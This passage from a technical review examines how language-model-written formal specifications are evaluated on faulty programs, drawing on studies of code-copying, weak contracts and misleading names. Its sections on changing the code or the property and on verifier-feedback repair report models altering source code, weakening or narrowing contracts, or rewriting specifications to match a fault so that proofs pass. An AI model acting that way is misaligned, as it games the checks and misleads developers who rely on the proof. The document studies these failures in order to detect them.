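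Claude's patches passed the projects' hidden tests more often when it was given a correct specification. Without one, they passed on 85.0% of the issues. With the benchmark's specification, they passed on 95.1%, although part of the gain came from learning which functions to change. When Claude wrote its own specification first, the pass rate stayed between 83.8% and 85.6%. Those specifications failed the audit on 92.3% of the issues Claude did not resolve and on 50.5% of those it did. A hard issue could cause both a bad specification and a bad patch, so this comparison doesn't prove that one led to the other.

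The audit is also less certain than the proofs. Language models do the auditing, and Ma, Mikek and colleagues describe the models' verdicts as evidence rather than proof. The benchmark's reference for intent is the accepted fix, together with the issue and the project's tests, so any gaps in that fix are also gaps in the reference.

### Changing the code or the property

A proof applies only to the code and the specification that the verifier received, and a model that writes annotations may edit either. Suppose a developer gives a model the shop's faulty function with the correct postcondition, "free exactly when the total is 50 or more", and asks for whatever else the verifier needs. The proof ought to fail. The model could make it succeed in several ways:

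- It could change `>` to `>=` in the function. This is the right repair, but if the shop keeps running the old file, the proof is about a different program.
- It could weaken the postcondition so that it covers only orders of 100 or more.
- It could add a precondition that the total is not 50. The postcondition still looks right, but the contract no longer applies to the one order that the code gets wrong.

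*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* measured how often models make such changes. The researchers gave three models 303 C functions, each with its intended behaviour described in three ways, and checked all 2,727 outputs by hand. In 9.0% of them, the model changed the source code. More than half of those changes caused compiler errors, which a verifier would catch, but 102 were small changes in what the code did, such as adding or deleting an `if` statement. The models also weakened the contract in 4% of the outputs and changed its meaning in some other way in 3%. The study reports that 31.4% of all outputs verified, but not how many of those had altered code or contracts.

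The Java experiments help fill that gap, because Misu and colleagues checked specifications that had already passed for altered code. They found it in 840 cases (5.6%), and in 657 of those the model had changed the method body. An evaluator can catch this automatically by comparing the code before and after. Spec-Harness gives such outputs a score of zero, and SpecAgent allows its models to edit only the annotations. The VeriFast researchers warn that a complete ban on changes would leave some programs impossible to verify, because they need changes to the code or a stronger contract.

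Changes to the property are harder to detect. Of the 116 weakened contracts in the VeriFast study, 114 came from prompts that described the behaviour in English, so there was no formal contract to compare with the result. The researchers who judged whether each contract kept its meaning reached only fair agreement before discussion (a Cohen's kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They attributed many disagreements to ambiguity in the English descriptions.

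A legitimate technique for completing a proof can remove an intended requirement. *KBSpec* (Wang and Sun, 2026) describes a Java function that adds integers. Its postcondition fails verification because a large enough sum overflows, or exceeds the largest number the variable can hold. The tool retrieves advice from the verifier's tutorial, the model adds a precondition that limits the inputs, and the proof succeeds. The precondition is correct if the function is meant to add only small numbers, but if customers' accounts can exceed the limit, the overflow is a bug and the precondition hides it by excluding the inputs that cause it. The verifier accepts the contract in both cases, and KBSpec would count the advice as helpful in both because it checks only whether advice turns a failed proof into a successful one.

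## Testing inferred specifications on faulty code

A specification of a program's current behaviour matches a specification of its intended behaviour wherever the code is correct. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs a program with a known fault and a corrected version of it.

### The paired test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Give a model the faulty program and ask for a specification. Include the comments, callers and documents that a developer would normally supply, but leave out the corrected version, the bug report and any test that exposes the fault. Don't mention that the code is wrong.
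2. Check the specification against the faulty program.
3. Check the same specification against the corrected program.
4. Classify the specification by the two results.

For the shop that wants free delivery from 50 upwards, the outcomes look like this:

| Delivery is free … | Faulty code (`total > 50`) | Corrected code (`total >= 50`) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly when the total is above 50 | passes | fails | code-copying |
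| exactly when the total is 50 or more | fails | passes | faithful |
| whenever the total is 100 or more | passes | passes | weak |
| exactly when the total is 40 or more | fails | fails | invalid |

An invalid specification contradicts both versions. The one in the table would look faithful if the evaluator tried only an order of 50, because it correctly requires free delivery there. An order of 45 reveals the mistake, so the evaluator should run both versions on a full set of tests, not just the input that triggers the fault.

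The verdict covers only one fault. A specification whose only condition is that an order of exactly 50 gets free delivery would count as faithful, although it leaves every other order unconstrained. A specification with several conditions can also hide a copied fault. If one condition denies free delivery to an order of 50 and another grants it to an order of 40, the specification fails on both versions and looks simply invalid. Checking each condition separately reveals the copied fault.

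To show that a program violates its specification, the evaluator needs an input on which the program's output violates the postcondition. A failed proof is not enough, because the verifier may have run out of time. If the input violates the precondition, the evaluator should record the case as excluded. Loop invariants describe the inner workings of one program, so only the preconditions and postconditions carry over to the corrected version.

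Two experiments show why a test must give the model faulty code without warning it of the fault. *SpecMind* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used 384 pairs of wrong and correct contest programs and generated postconditions that told up to 39.6% of the pairs apart. The model wrote them from the correct program, so it had no fault to copy, and the result shows how well a specification of good code might catch a later mistake. In the SWE-PROOF experiment, Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the old code and an issue describing what was wrong with it, and nearly all the resulting specifications rejected the old code. A developer who wants a specification of code that seems to work has no such issue to give the model.

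### Where the faulty programs come from

Mutants are the easiest source of faulty code to obtain, because the evaluator creates the fault and already has the corrected version. But they may not resemble real mistakes. Lahiri argues that good test cases should reflect the errors that people, and increasingly AI systems, actually make.

An experiment by Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, suggests that it matters whether the faults are accidental or deliberate. They had GPT-3.5 write 200 ordinary solutions to each of 164 Python problems and kept the wrong ones. They then asked for 200 more with a deliberate error. GPT-4 wrote simple postconditions from the problem descriptions, and the correct postconditions rejected an average of 40% of the accidental faults but 52% when the deliberate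 ones were included. An evaluation that relied on deliberate faults would have made the postconditions look more useful than they were.

Programming contests supply many faulty programs written by people, along with precise problem statements and many tests, so there is little doubt about what each program should do. But the programs are short and have no callers, and Tambon and Papadakis (2026) note in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* that variables in these programs often have meaningless names. A model working on ordinary company code would have more evidence of intent, but usually a less complete statement of requirements.

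Historical bug fixes come closest to that situation, because the faulty code still has its real comments and surroundings. However, the project's tests may be too thin to show whether a specification is right. Ma and colleagues found such gaps when they checked Claude's patches for the SWE-PROOF issues. For 26.8% of the issues, the patch passed every hidden test, but a language-model auditor found an input on which the patch behaved differently from the accepted fix. A specification that is wrong on such an input would also pass on the corrected code and count as faithful.

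### Real bugs in Java projects

Endres and colleagues also ran the paired test on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs and their fixes. They used 525 bugs, whose fixes changed 840 methods. For each method, GPT-4 and the open model StarChat wrote 10 postconditions with the faulty method body in the prompt and 10 without it. Both prompts included as much of the surrounding class as would fit, along with the comments from the source file, mainly the method's own documentation. The models did not see the bug report.

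A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed all the relevant tests on the fixed version and failed at least one on the faulty version. This is the "faithful" result in the table above. The models' postconditions caught 64 of the 525 bugs (12.2%).

That figure is generous because it pools two models and two prompts, which gave each method 40 attempts. The best single setting, GPT-4 with the faulty code, caught 47 bugs (9%). Only 39% of the postconditions in that setting compiled and passed the tests on the fixed version, so a developer would have to pick out the useful ones from many that were broken or wrong.

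GPT-4 caught only 35 bugs when it didn't see the faulty body. Seeing the faulty code therefore helped on balance, probably because the comments were often incomplete and the code helped the model write assertions that compiled. We can't tell how often GPT-4 copied the fault, because a postcondition that copies it fails on the fixed version and the published results don't separate those failures from others.

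Weak postconditions may explain many of the missed bugs. The prompt asked for a simple postcondition covering one aspect of the method, because this had produced more correct answers on the Python problems. But on those problems, GPT-4's simple postconditions rejected 52% of the faulty programs, while those meant to cover everything rejected 85%.

Two of the successes show where the intent came from. In the Apache Commons CLI library, a method's documentation gave the number of characters to display per line, but an indentation bug made some lines too long. Without seeing the method body, GPT-4 wrote an assertion that no line may exceed the limit. In Apache Commons Math, the comment on a method said only that it returns "a new line with reversed direction", and the code lost precision in computing it. Here GPT-4 was given the faulty code, which subtracts the old direction from zero. GPT-4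 combined this with general mathematical knowledge and wrote an assertion that the new direction must be the exact negative of the old one. The imprecise result violated this assertion.

Endres and colleagues compared these results with TOGA, a neural network that predicts test oracles, and with Daikon. TOGA caught 42 bugs from the same set, but the postconditions caught only five of those, mostly because TOGA specialises in missing or unexpected exceptions. Daikon learned from runs of the faulty version. On the 101 bugs that either of the other approaches caught, it found three conditions that distinguished the faulty version from the fixed one, and two of those were artefacts of the tests. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Daikon because it leaves out bugs that only Daikon could have caught.

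### Contest programs that may be wrong

Wang and colleagues tested more recent models on 1,403 C programs that people had submitted as solutions to 500 contest problems. 500 of the programs were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote the programs so that each had a function with ordinary arguments and a return value, and the researchers used the contest tests to check that the results had not changed. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro then wrote specifications in ACSL, an annotation language for C. All three ran with thinking modes off, so the results may understate what they can do. The verifier Frama-C had 30 seconds to prove each specification.

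On the correct programs, Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of input:

| Input | Specifications verified, out of 1,500 |
|---|---|
| code only | 341 (22.7%) |
| requirement and code | 277 (18.5%) |
| requirement and function signature | 139 (9.3%) |

GPT-5.5 accounts for most of the gap between the top two rows. It verified 183 programs from the code alone and 126 when it also had the requirement, while the other two models' counts hardly changed.

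One of the contest problems shows how a requirement can make a proof harder. The task is to compute the number of cells in a diamond shape, where each size is defined by adding a layer to the previous one. The program computes 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given the requirement, GPT-5.5 wrote a layer-by-layer definition, and Frama-C could not prove that it matched the formula. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1, and Frama-C proved this immediately. The proof would have been just as quick if the formula in the code had been wrong, so the higher verification rate for code alone is no evidence of better specifications.

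For the 903 incorrect programs, the models received both the requirement and the code, with no hint that the code was wrong. Wang and colleagues did not try code-only input on these programs, although it would have been the most likely to produce copying.

| Result on incorrect programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| invalid syntax | 176 | 413 | 390 |
| failed verification, labelled faithful | 235 | 222 | 219 |
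| failed verification, labelled wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| failed verification, unclassified | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| passed verification, labelled code-copying | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| passed verification, labelled weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |

Each model produced a specification labelled faithful for about a quarter of the programs. Across the three models, 185 specifications wrongly passed, of which 111 were labelled code-copying and 74 were labelled weak.

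Those 185 are only 7% of all attempts, partly because Frama-C could prove little about programs with loops, correct or incorrect. For programs without loops, 57% of attempts passed on correct code and 22% on incorrect code. If a developer had equal numbers of correct and incorrect loop-free programs, about 28% of the successful proofs would be for incorrect ones. GPT-5.5 did better than the other two, with 62% passing on correct code and 9% on incorrect code.

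### How far to trust the labels

Wang and colleagues did not run each specification on a corrected program. They ran the incorrect program on up to 40 contest tests with E-ACSL, a tool that turns annotations into checks and stops the program when one fails. They then calculated what share of the wrong answers got through without a violation, and what share of the runs with right answers the checks stopped. The labels follow from these two shares and the verifier's result:

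| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers stopped | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | under 60% | not considered | faithful |
| fails | 60% or more | not considered | wrong |
| passes | 60% or more | and at most 10% | weak |
| passes | under 60% | or over 10% | code-copying |

The rule for the specifications that passed has a logical problem. If Frama-C has proved that a program meets a specification, the program cannot violate the postcondition on any input that the precondition allows. So, apart from differences in how the two tools interpret the code, a run can stop only because its input violates the precondition.

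The rule mislabels specifications of the shop's function. The specification "free exactly when the total is above 50" verifies and stops no runs, so all the wrong answers get through and the rule labels it weak. A specification with the correct postcondition and a precondition that the total is not 50 also verifies, but it stops every run that would have given a wrong answer. The rule labels it code-copying, although the paired test would label it weak. As published, the rule mostly detects restrictive preconditions.

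The human labels are therefore better evidence that copying is more common than weakness. Wang and colleagues compared the automatic labels with human labels for 50 specifications per model, and the totals imply that half of each sample had passed verification. Of the 150 specifications, 48 were code-copying and 27 were weak according to the human labels, compared with 45 and 30 according to the automatic labels. Agreement across all categories was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 to 0.57 depending on the model, or 0.67 to 0.72 without the unclassified cases. Wang and colleagues had used the human labels to choose the thresholds, so agreement on new cases might be lower. The agreement they found is also surprisingly high for a rule that should label plain copying as weak, which suggests that some runs stopped for reasons the published description doesn't cover.

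The labels for specifications that failed verification are also imprecise. A specification that no output could satisfy would fail verification and stop every run. The rule would label it faithful because the rule doesn't check whether right answers pass, whereas the paired test would label it invalid. The "wrong" label covers 368 specifications that let most wrong answers through. Some of these may have copied the fault but failed verification for another reason, such as a missing loop invariant, so copying could be more common than the 111 labelled cases suggest.

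Another 501 specifications, 29% of those with valid syntax, have no useful label. The share is 42% for GPT-5.5, which tended to write complicated definitions that E-ACSL couldn't check. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the unlabelled specifications may be good. In a sample of 150, the human analysis left only 7 unclassified, compared with 30 for the automatic method, and found 41 faithful specifications, compared with 29. So the true share of faithful specifications could be above or below a quarter.

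The benchmark has a correct program for each problem, with the same arguments and return value as the incorrect ones, so it could support a proper paired test. Running each contract on the correct program would separate the specifications that passed into weak ones, which would accept the right answers, and ones that copy the incorrect code, which would reject some of them.

### Repair with verifier feedback

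Many specification generators return the verifier's error message to the model and have it try again. Suppose a model looks at the shop's faulty function and correctly specifies that delivery is free when the total is 50 or more. The proof fails, but the error message doesn't show whether the code or the specification is wrong, and the model may change only the specification. It can weaken or narrow the contract, as described earlier, or replace `>=` with `>`. The proof then succeeds and the fault stays hidden.

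*SpecGen* (2024) describes a typical loop, in which the model revises its specification until the verifier accepts it or the attempts run out. If none is accepted, the tool makes small changes to the rejected specification and selects the variants most likely to pass. When Misu and colleagues ran SpecGen's prompts on two Java benchmarks, 33.5% of the specifications that verified had no postcondition. The loop may not be the only cause, because another set of prompts that also used verifier feedback led to missing postconditions in only 2.6% of cases.

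Misu and colleagues also used a program to search for better prompts. The program scored a specification 1.0 if it verified, 0.3 if it had one verification error and less if it had more. On the shop's faulty function, the code-copying specification would score 1.0 and the faithful one 0.3. Even on ordinary benchmarks, the search helped little. It raised the weakest prompt's verification rate from 39.8% to 46.6% on one benchmark, but it never beat the best handwritten prompt.

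Other kinds of feedback have the same bias if they come from the given code. SpecMind, by Le and colleagues, gives the model feedback on whether its postcondition agrees with the function's observed behaviour and whether it rejects mutants. On correct Python programs, the share of correct postconditions rose from 73.3% with a single attempt to 99.4% with up to 12, and the average share of mutants rejected rose from 36.0% to 89.6%. With a faulty function, the same feedback would reward the model for describing the fault more precisely.

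*SpecLoop* (2026) applies a similar idea to hardware designs. A model describes a circuit, a second step rebuilds the circuit from the description, and a checker tests whether the two circuits are equivalent. In one example, the model described a counter's reset as asynchronous, meaning it takes effect without waiting for the next clock tick. The original reset was synchronous, so the checker found a mismatch and the model corrected its description. This is a good way to document what a circuit does. But if the designers had wanted an asynchronous reset and built a synchronous one by mistake, the loop would have replaced a correct statement of intent with a description of the error.

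Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this with a method called RULER. The model first infers the preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone, and only then uses the code to write the full specification. In the repair version, the model gets up to three rounds of verifier feedback. A language-model judge can stop the process if it classifies the specification as matching the requirement, even if the proof has failed. They also tested AutoSpec, an earlier tool that annotates a program piece by piece, but left out its usual repair step.

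| Method | Correct programs verified | Incorrect programs with a faithful specification | Faithful share of specifications with valid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic prompt | 18.5% | 25.0% | 39% |
| AutoSpec without repair | 15.5% | 21.5% | 44% |
| RULER, two stages | 16.5% | 25.1% | 40% |
| RULER, two stages and repair | 24.3% | 29.5% | 36% |

Separating the stages made almost no difference on incorrect programs. Repair seems to have helped, but mainly by fixing syntax errors. The number of syntactically valid specifications for these programs rose from 1,730 with the basic prompt to 2,205, while the share labelled faithful fell for all three models. GPT-5.5 produced its highest number of faithful specifications after one round of repair and fewer after further rounds, so the judge evidently did not stop the repairs soon enough. These comparisons depend on the automatic labels, so small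 differences mean little.

A safer approach is to restrict what the model may revise. *Inferring Loop Invariants using Postconditions* (2009) uses the term "Assertion Inference Paradox" for the underlying problem that a proof of correctness is circular if the specification came from the program itself. The paper avoids this by taking the postcondition from outside the program and inferring only the loop invariants needed for the proof. A repair loop could do the same by keeping the preconditions and postconditions unchanged once a person or model has derived them from the requirement. If the proof still fails, somebody has to examine the code. The shop's function has no loop, so the model would have nothing left to revise, and the conflict over an order of 50 would stay visible.

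Feedback can also come from tests with known answers. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), models wrote annotations for 110 programs in the verification language Dafny. Once a program verified, the researchers added negative tests, false statements that the verifier should be unable to prove. If it proved one, the model got an error message and tried again. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote several different postconditions for the same method. The method verified with all of them, and only the tests revealed which were wrong. For the delivery rule, the important test is that an order of 50 gets free delivery. That test has to come from someone who knows the rule, because one recorded from the current program would push the model towards the fault.

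### Judging the program without a formal specification

Checking whether a program meets a written requirement may not require a formal specification. *HoarePrompt* (Bouras, Dai and colleagues, 2025) has a model work through the code and describe in prose what is true after each block. For a loop, the full version describes the first three iterations and generalises from them. In response to a final prompt, the model judges whether the annotated code matches the requirement. For the shop, the model might write "returns true if the total is more than 50" and compare that with "free from 50". An accurate description of the fault is useful here because the model compares it with the requirement instead of treating it as the requirement.

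Bouras and colleagues measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification, 0 for chance and negative for worse than chance. On their own contest programs, HoarePrompt scored 61% higher than prompting the model to reason directly about the code and requirement.

Wang and colleagues then compared HoarePrompt with their formal specifications on 557 of their programs. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt correctly classified 87.5% of the correct programs and 93.6% of the incorrect ones. Its average coefficient across the three models was 0.58. The version that described loop iterations separately did worse with every model and used two to four times as many tokens, although this technique had improved results in the original study.

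The published coefficients for the basic formal specifications are between −0.47 and −0.58, which would be much worse than guessing, but these figures are misleading. Under the stated method, a program counts as correct only if Frama-C verifies it against the specification. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, 83 of the 903 incorrect programs were wrongly verified, or 9.2%, but the published false-positive rate is 75.4%. That is exactly the share of incorrect programs for which the model had no specification labelled faithful, so the calculation counts many failed proofs as passes. Using the actual verification results for all 1,403 programs, the coefficients are 0.08 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.12 for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. HoarePrompt is still clearly better, mainly because most correct programs fail formal verification.

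GPT-5.5 could therefore usually recognise a wrong program, even though only about a quarter of the wrong programs got a specification labelled faithful. Expressing the requirement in a form that the tools can check seems to be harder than understanding it. A correct formal specification is still useful because developers can rerun it whenever the code changes, while HoarePrompt has to make a new judgement each time.

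Tambon and Papadakis hide the code from the model that judges the program's output. Their method, TRAILS, has a model choose varied inputs based on the requirement, runs the program on them, and has the model judge whether each output is right. In one contest problem, Alice and Bob play a coin game in which Alice goes first. A model that saw the faulty code followed the code's logic and accepted Bob as the winner of a game Alice should have won, while a model that saw only the requirement, input and output detected the contradiction. With a suitable threshold, TRAILS scored higher than HoarePrompt for all three models on both datasets, although these were open models, smaller than the ones Wang and colleagues used.

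TRAILS would probably still miss the shop's fault. It tries at most nine inputs and accepts a program if the model approves at least 80% of the outputs, the threshold that worked best overall. Even if one of nine inputs is an order of exactly 50 and the model correctly rejects that output, the program scores 89% and passes because the other eight outputs are right. For a fault that affects a single value, one confirmed wrong answer should be enough to reject the program.

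## Finding out which evidence the model follows

The paired test can show that a specification reproduces a fault, but not why. The model may have read the faulty line, followed an outdated comment or generalised from an existing test. The remedy depends on the cause, since hiding the code won't help if the fault came from a misleading comment. To find the cause, an evaluator can keep the intent fixed, change one input at a time and see whether the specification changes.

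For the shop that wants free delivery from 50 upwards, the inputs could vary like this:

| Input | Agrees with the intent | Contradicts it | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| code | `total >= 50` | `total > 50` | left out |
| name of the constant 50 | `MINIMUM_FOR_FREE_DELIVERY` | `HIGHEST_PAID_TOTAL` | `LIMIT` |
| comment | "free from 50" | "free above 50" | none |
| requirement | "free from 50" | an outdated "free above 50" | none |
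| existing test | an order of 50 is free | an order of 50 is not free | no test at 50 |

A model's answers vary from run to run, so the evaluator should request several specifications for each combination and count how many give free delivery at exactly 50. If 18 out of 20 do so when the code uses `>=`, but only 5 out of 20 when it uses `>` and everything else is the same, the model is relying heavily on the code. The evaluator should also compare different combinations, because a model might follow the code only when it is given no requirement. Wang and colleagues left out that case for incorrect programs.

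### The same assertion beside correct and faulty code

Konstantinou and colleagues ran a controlled experiment of this kind on test assertions. They took tests that EvoSuite had generated for 24 Java repositories, assumed the original code was correct, and made faulty versions with a mutation tool. For wrong assertions, they used ones written by a GPT model that failed on the original code. They then showed four models from 2023 and 2024 a method, a test and an assertion, and asked each model to say in one word whether the assertion was correct.

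In the fullest version of the prompt, which included the method's documentation and the whole class, DeepSeek V3 accepted 55.2% of the correct assertions beside correct code and 39.0% beside faulty code. The assertions were the same, so the change in the code caused the 16-point drop. The researchers concluded that the models follow what the code does. This is plausible, because the correct assertion fails on the faulty code. But the models' verdicts on wrong assertions suggest another explanation:

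| Model | Correct assertions accepted, correct code | Correct assertions accepted, faulty code | Wrong assertions accepted, correct code | Wrong assertions accepted, faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 22.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% | 37.5% | 15.7% |
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% | 51.6% | 23.1% |

All four models accepted fewer correct assertions and fewer wrong ones when the assertions were shown with faulty code. For DeepSeek V3, acceptance of wrong assertions fell by 15 points, almost as much as acceptance of correct ones. For GPT-3.5-turbo and Codestral, it fell much further. Copying doesn't explain the drop for wrong assertions, because a model that copies the code's behaviour would treat an assertion that contradicts both versions of the code the same way whichever version it saw. The models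 may reject more assertions of any kind when the code looks odd.

The way to separate the two explanations is to use a wrong assertion that the faulty code satisfies. Suppose a function returns the delivery charge, and for an order of 50 the correct code returns 0 and the faulty code returns 5. Beside the faulty code, three kinds of model would respond as follows:

| Assertion about an order of 50 | Follows the code | Rejects more of everything | Follows the intent |
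|---|---|---|---|
| the charge is 0 (correct) | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| the charge is 5 (matches the fault) | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| the charge is 7 (matches neither) | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Konstantinou and colleagues did not match their wrong assertions to the faults, so most were probably like "the charge is 7" and did not match the faulty code's output. An evaluator can easily produce assertions that do match it by running the faulty code and turning its result into an assertion.

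The models' explanations support both readings. In one case, a model rejected a correct assertion, saying the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the faulty code. In other cases, a model rejected correct assertions as too vague, a reason unrelated to the fault. A model's explanation may also not describe what produced its verdict, so the missing experiment would be better evidence.

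The researchers repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. It accepted 92.5% of the correct assertions when the code beside them was correct and 65.4% when the code was faulty. It was much better than the older models at recognising correct assertions, but its 27-point drop with faulty code was larger than any of theirs. The published results for GPT-5-mini don't include wrong assertions, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to copying.

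Comparing the shorter and longer prompts gives some idea of what each input contributes. For DeepSeek V3, adding the documentation raised acceptance of correct assertions by about 6 points when the code shown was correct and 5 points when it was faulty. Adding the rest of the class raised acceptance by another 6 points with correct code but lowered it by 2 with faulty code. The class also helped GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini mainly when the code was correct, although Codestral gained about 9 points in both cases. This pattern is consistent with documentation being evidence of intent and the surrounding code mostly helping a model work out what the method does. However, the documentation also made models more likely to accept assertions in general, including wrong ones. With faulty code, it raised GPT-4o-mini's acceptance of correct assertions by 2 points and of wrong ones by 6.

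Konstantinou and colleagues also had models write assertions. With the fullest prompt, 75.9% of DeepSeek V3's assertions passed. But this part of the study used only correct code, where a model that copies the code and a model that follows the intent would write the same assertion. The study's evidence of copying therefore comes from models judging assertions, and doesn't directly show whether models also copy the code when they write assertions.

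### Tests written from incorrect code

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, studied writing directly. They had 11 models write tests for 470 short Python tasks and varied whether the prompt contained the task description, the code or both. The incorrect programs were ones that models had written for the same tasks. Averaged over the three sets of tasks, the results were:

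| Input | Tests that pass on the correct program | Incorrect programs detected |
|---|---|---|
| description only | 72.4% | 69.0% |
| description and correct code | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| description and incorrect code | 47.1% | 63.3% |
| correct code only | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| incorrect code only | 47.0% | 42.1% |

When the prompt included a description, replacing correct code with incorrect code reduced the share of correct tests from 73.9% to 47.1%. Adding a description to a prompt with incorrect code hardly changed that share but raised fault detection from 42.1% to 63.3%, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the description's benefit. Detection can improve without accuracy because one correct test on the right input is enough to expose a fault, even if many of the other tests are wrong.

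(One model's published results, for Llama 3, are identical with and without the description whenever the code is incorrect. This looks like a mistake in the tables, but leaving the model out wouldn't change either conclusion.)

Incorrect code also led the models to make mistakes other than copying. When they saw only incorrect code, 53% of their tests failed on the correct program but only 35% passed on the incorrect one, so at least 18% must have failed on both. Some copying did take place, since fewer tests (26%) passed on the incorrect program when the models saw correct code. But the published figures don't include how many tests passed on both programs, so we can't calculate exactly how many copied a fault.

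The evidence from real projects is weaker than the study's headline figure suggests. Huang and colleagues report that detection fell by 47%, from 13.5% to 7.1%, when the models saw incorrect code, but this counts only cases where every test for a function was correct. If any correct test counts, detection fell from 35.3% to 31.0%. The researchers also kept only 41 of the nearly 1,000 functions they tried, those for which at least one version of the code had led to correct tests.

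More recent studies found the same problem with newer models. Charoosaei and colleagues cite an experiment on short functions in which fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when tests were written from faulty code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, used 11 models to generate more than 100,000 tests from the faulty and fixed versions of 318 methods in Defects4J.

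One of their examples shows copying clearly. A method in the Apache Commons Lang library should treat two texts as equal if they have the same characters, even if the program stores them in different kinds of object. The faulty version returns false when the kinds differ. The researchers used the same model and instructions to generate a test from the fixed code and another from the faulty code. Both tests used the same input, but the first asserted that the two texts are equal and the second asserted that they are not.

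Zhao and colleagues also found that when models wrote tests from fixed code, those whose tests covered more branches detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across models. The correlation was weak when the models wrote tests from faulty code. A test can run the faulty line and still miss the fault if it expects the wrong result.

### When models recognise the intent

Some studies seem to show the opposite. In *Specify What?*, Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2024) gave GPT-4 eight C programs with planted mistakes that resembled typing errors, and concluded that its specifications mostly followed the intent. One program was meant to classify triangles by their side lengths, and GPT-4 described the correct classification even though the faulty code did something else.

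Their main counterexample is a program that counts the single-letter edits needed to turn one word into another. GPT-4's annotations followed the loops in the faulty code. But these annotations were loop invariants, which have to describe the loop as written, so the example is weak evidence of copying. A faulty postcondition would have been much stronger evidence.

The same study shows that judging a model's understanding by its specification can be misleading. In its explanation, GPT-4 recognised a correct binary search program, but the contract it wrote required only that the result be 0 or 1. Renaming the function from `testme` to `Bsearch` noticeably improved the specification. Since GPT-4 had already recognised the algorithm, the name seems to have affected which properties it wrote down.

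Giving GPT-4 tests had mixed effects. When given two example runs of one program, it wrote a precondition that restricted both inputs to 0 or 1, because the examples contained no other values. Daikon makes the same mistake when its tests are too narrow. On the faulty programs, even telling GPT-4 which test runs had failed did not consistently help it notice the fault.

In *Seeking Specifications*, the follow-up study with DeepSeek-R1, Granberry and colleagues varied the code and the function names separately, using correct and faulty versions of 50 programs, each with its original names and with placeholders. DeepSeek-R1 detected the planted fault in 110 of 150 attempts with the original names and in 117 with placeholders, so it could usually find faults without the original names. It did worst on the more advanced famous algorithms, where it detected 9 of 30 faults with the original names.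 For example, it immediately recognised a method for adding decimal numbers accurately, but then used most of its reasoning to decide what to specify.

These results are compatible with the evidence of copying, because DeepSeek-R1 by default annotated the code "as is" even after identifying a fault. The researchers mainly analysed its reasoning and did not count how many final specifications were faithful.

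Evaluators can also vary the instruction. Asking for the intended behaviour improved DeepSeek-R1's specifications, but when Konstantinou and colleagues only warned GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy, it still based most of its verdicts on the code. The models and tasks differ, so it isn't clear why one prompt worked better. The warning may have been less effective because it didn't state which standard to use. An evaluator could test this by comparing three instructions on the same code: "specify this function", "specify this function, which may contain faults" and "specify what this function is intended to do, even if the code differs".

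### Why misleading names are needed

Konstantinou and colleagues tested the influence of names by replacing informative ones in 1,000 developer-written tests. They first changed test names such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` to `test0`, then variable names such as `path` to `var0`. With the fullest prompt, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 58.2% after the first change and to 47.1% after the second. Across the four models and three prompts, the total drop ranged from 2.4 to 15.4 percentage points.

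The losses show that the models used the names. They don't show what a model would do if a name were wrong, because the researchers replaced good names with meaningless ones. They also changed only the names in the tests, not those in the code. The researchers describe the effect in terms of recognising correct assertions, so part of the loss could again come from models rejecting more assertions of any kind.

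Placeholders can't settle the matter in the other direction either. If a model does equally well without a name, it can evidently manage without it, but it might still trust the name when it has one. To find out, the evaluator needs a name that contradicts the code. Here are the four combinations for the delivery rule, with the answer for an order of 50:

| Name of the constant 50 | Code | Model that reads the code | Model that goes by the name |
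|---|---|---|---|
| `MINIMUM_FOR_FREE_DELIVERY` | at 50 or more | free | free |
| `MINIMUM_FOR_FREE_DELIVERY` | above 50 | not free | free |
| `HIGHEST_PAID_TOTAL` | at 50 or more | free | not free |
| `HIGHEST_PAID_TOTAL` | above 50 | not free | not free |

When the name and the code agree, both models give the same answer, so only the two middle rows distinguish them. The case with faulty code and a good name resembles the triangle program. A model that relies on the name writes a faithful specification there, and an evaluator might credit it with understanding the program. But when correct code has a misleading name, the same model writes a specification that rejects the code. If the evaluator also supplies a requirement that reads "free from 50", a model that weighs the evidence sensibly should get both middle rows right.

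*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested names in this way with a tool that renames parts of a program without changing how it works. The models generally did worse as names became misleading or less informative, and their answers often followed the meaning that a false name suggested. Changing the prompt or fine-tuning the models did not remove the effect. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that misleading names also made reasoning models more likely to be confidently wrong. It would therefore be risky to assume that reasoning models ignore false names, even though DeepSeek-R1 coped well with placeholders.

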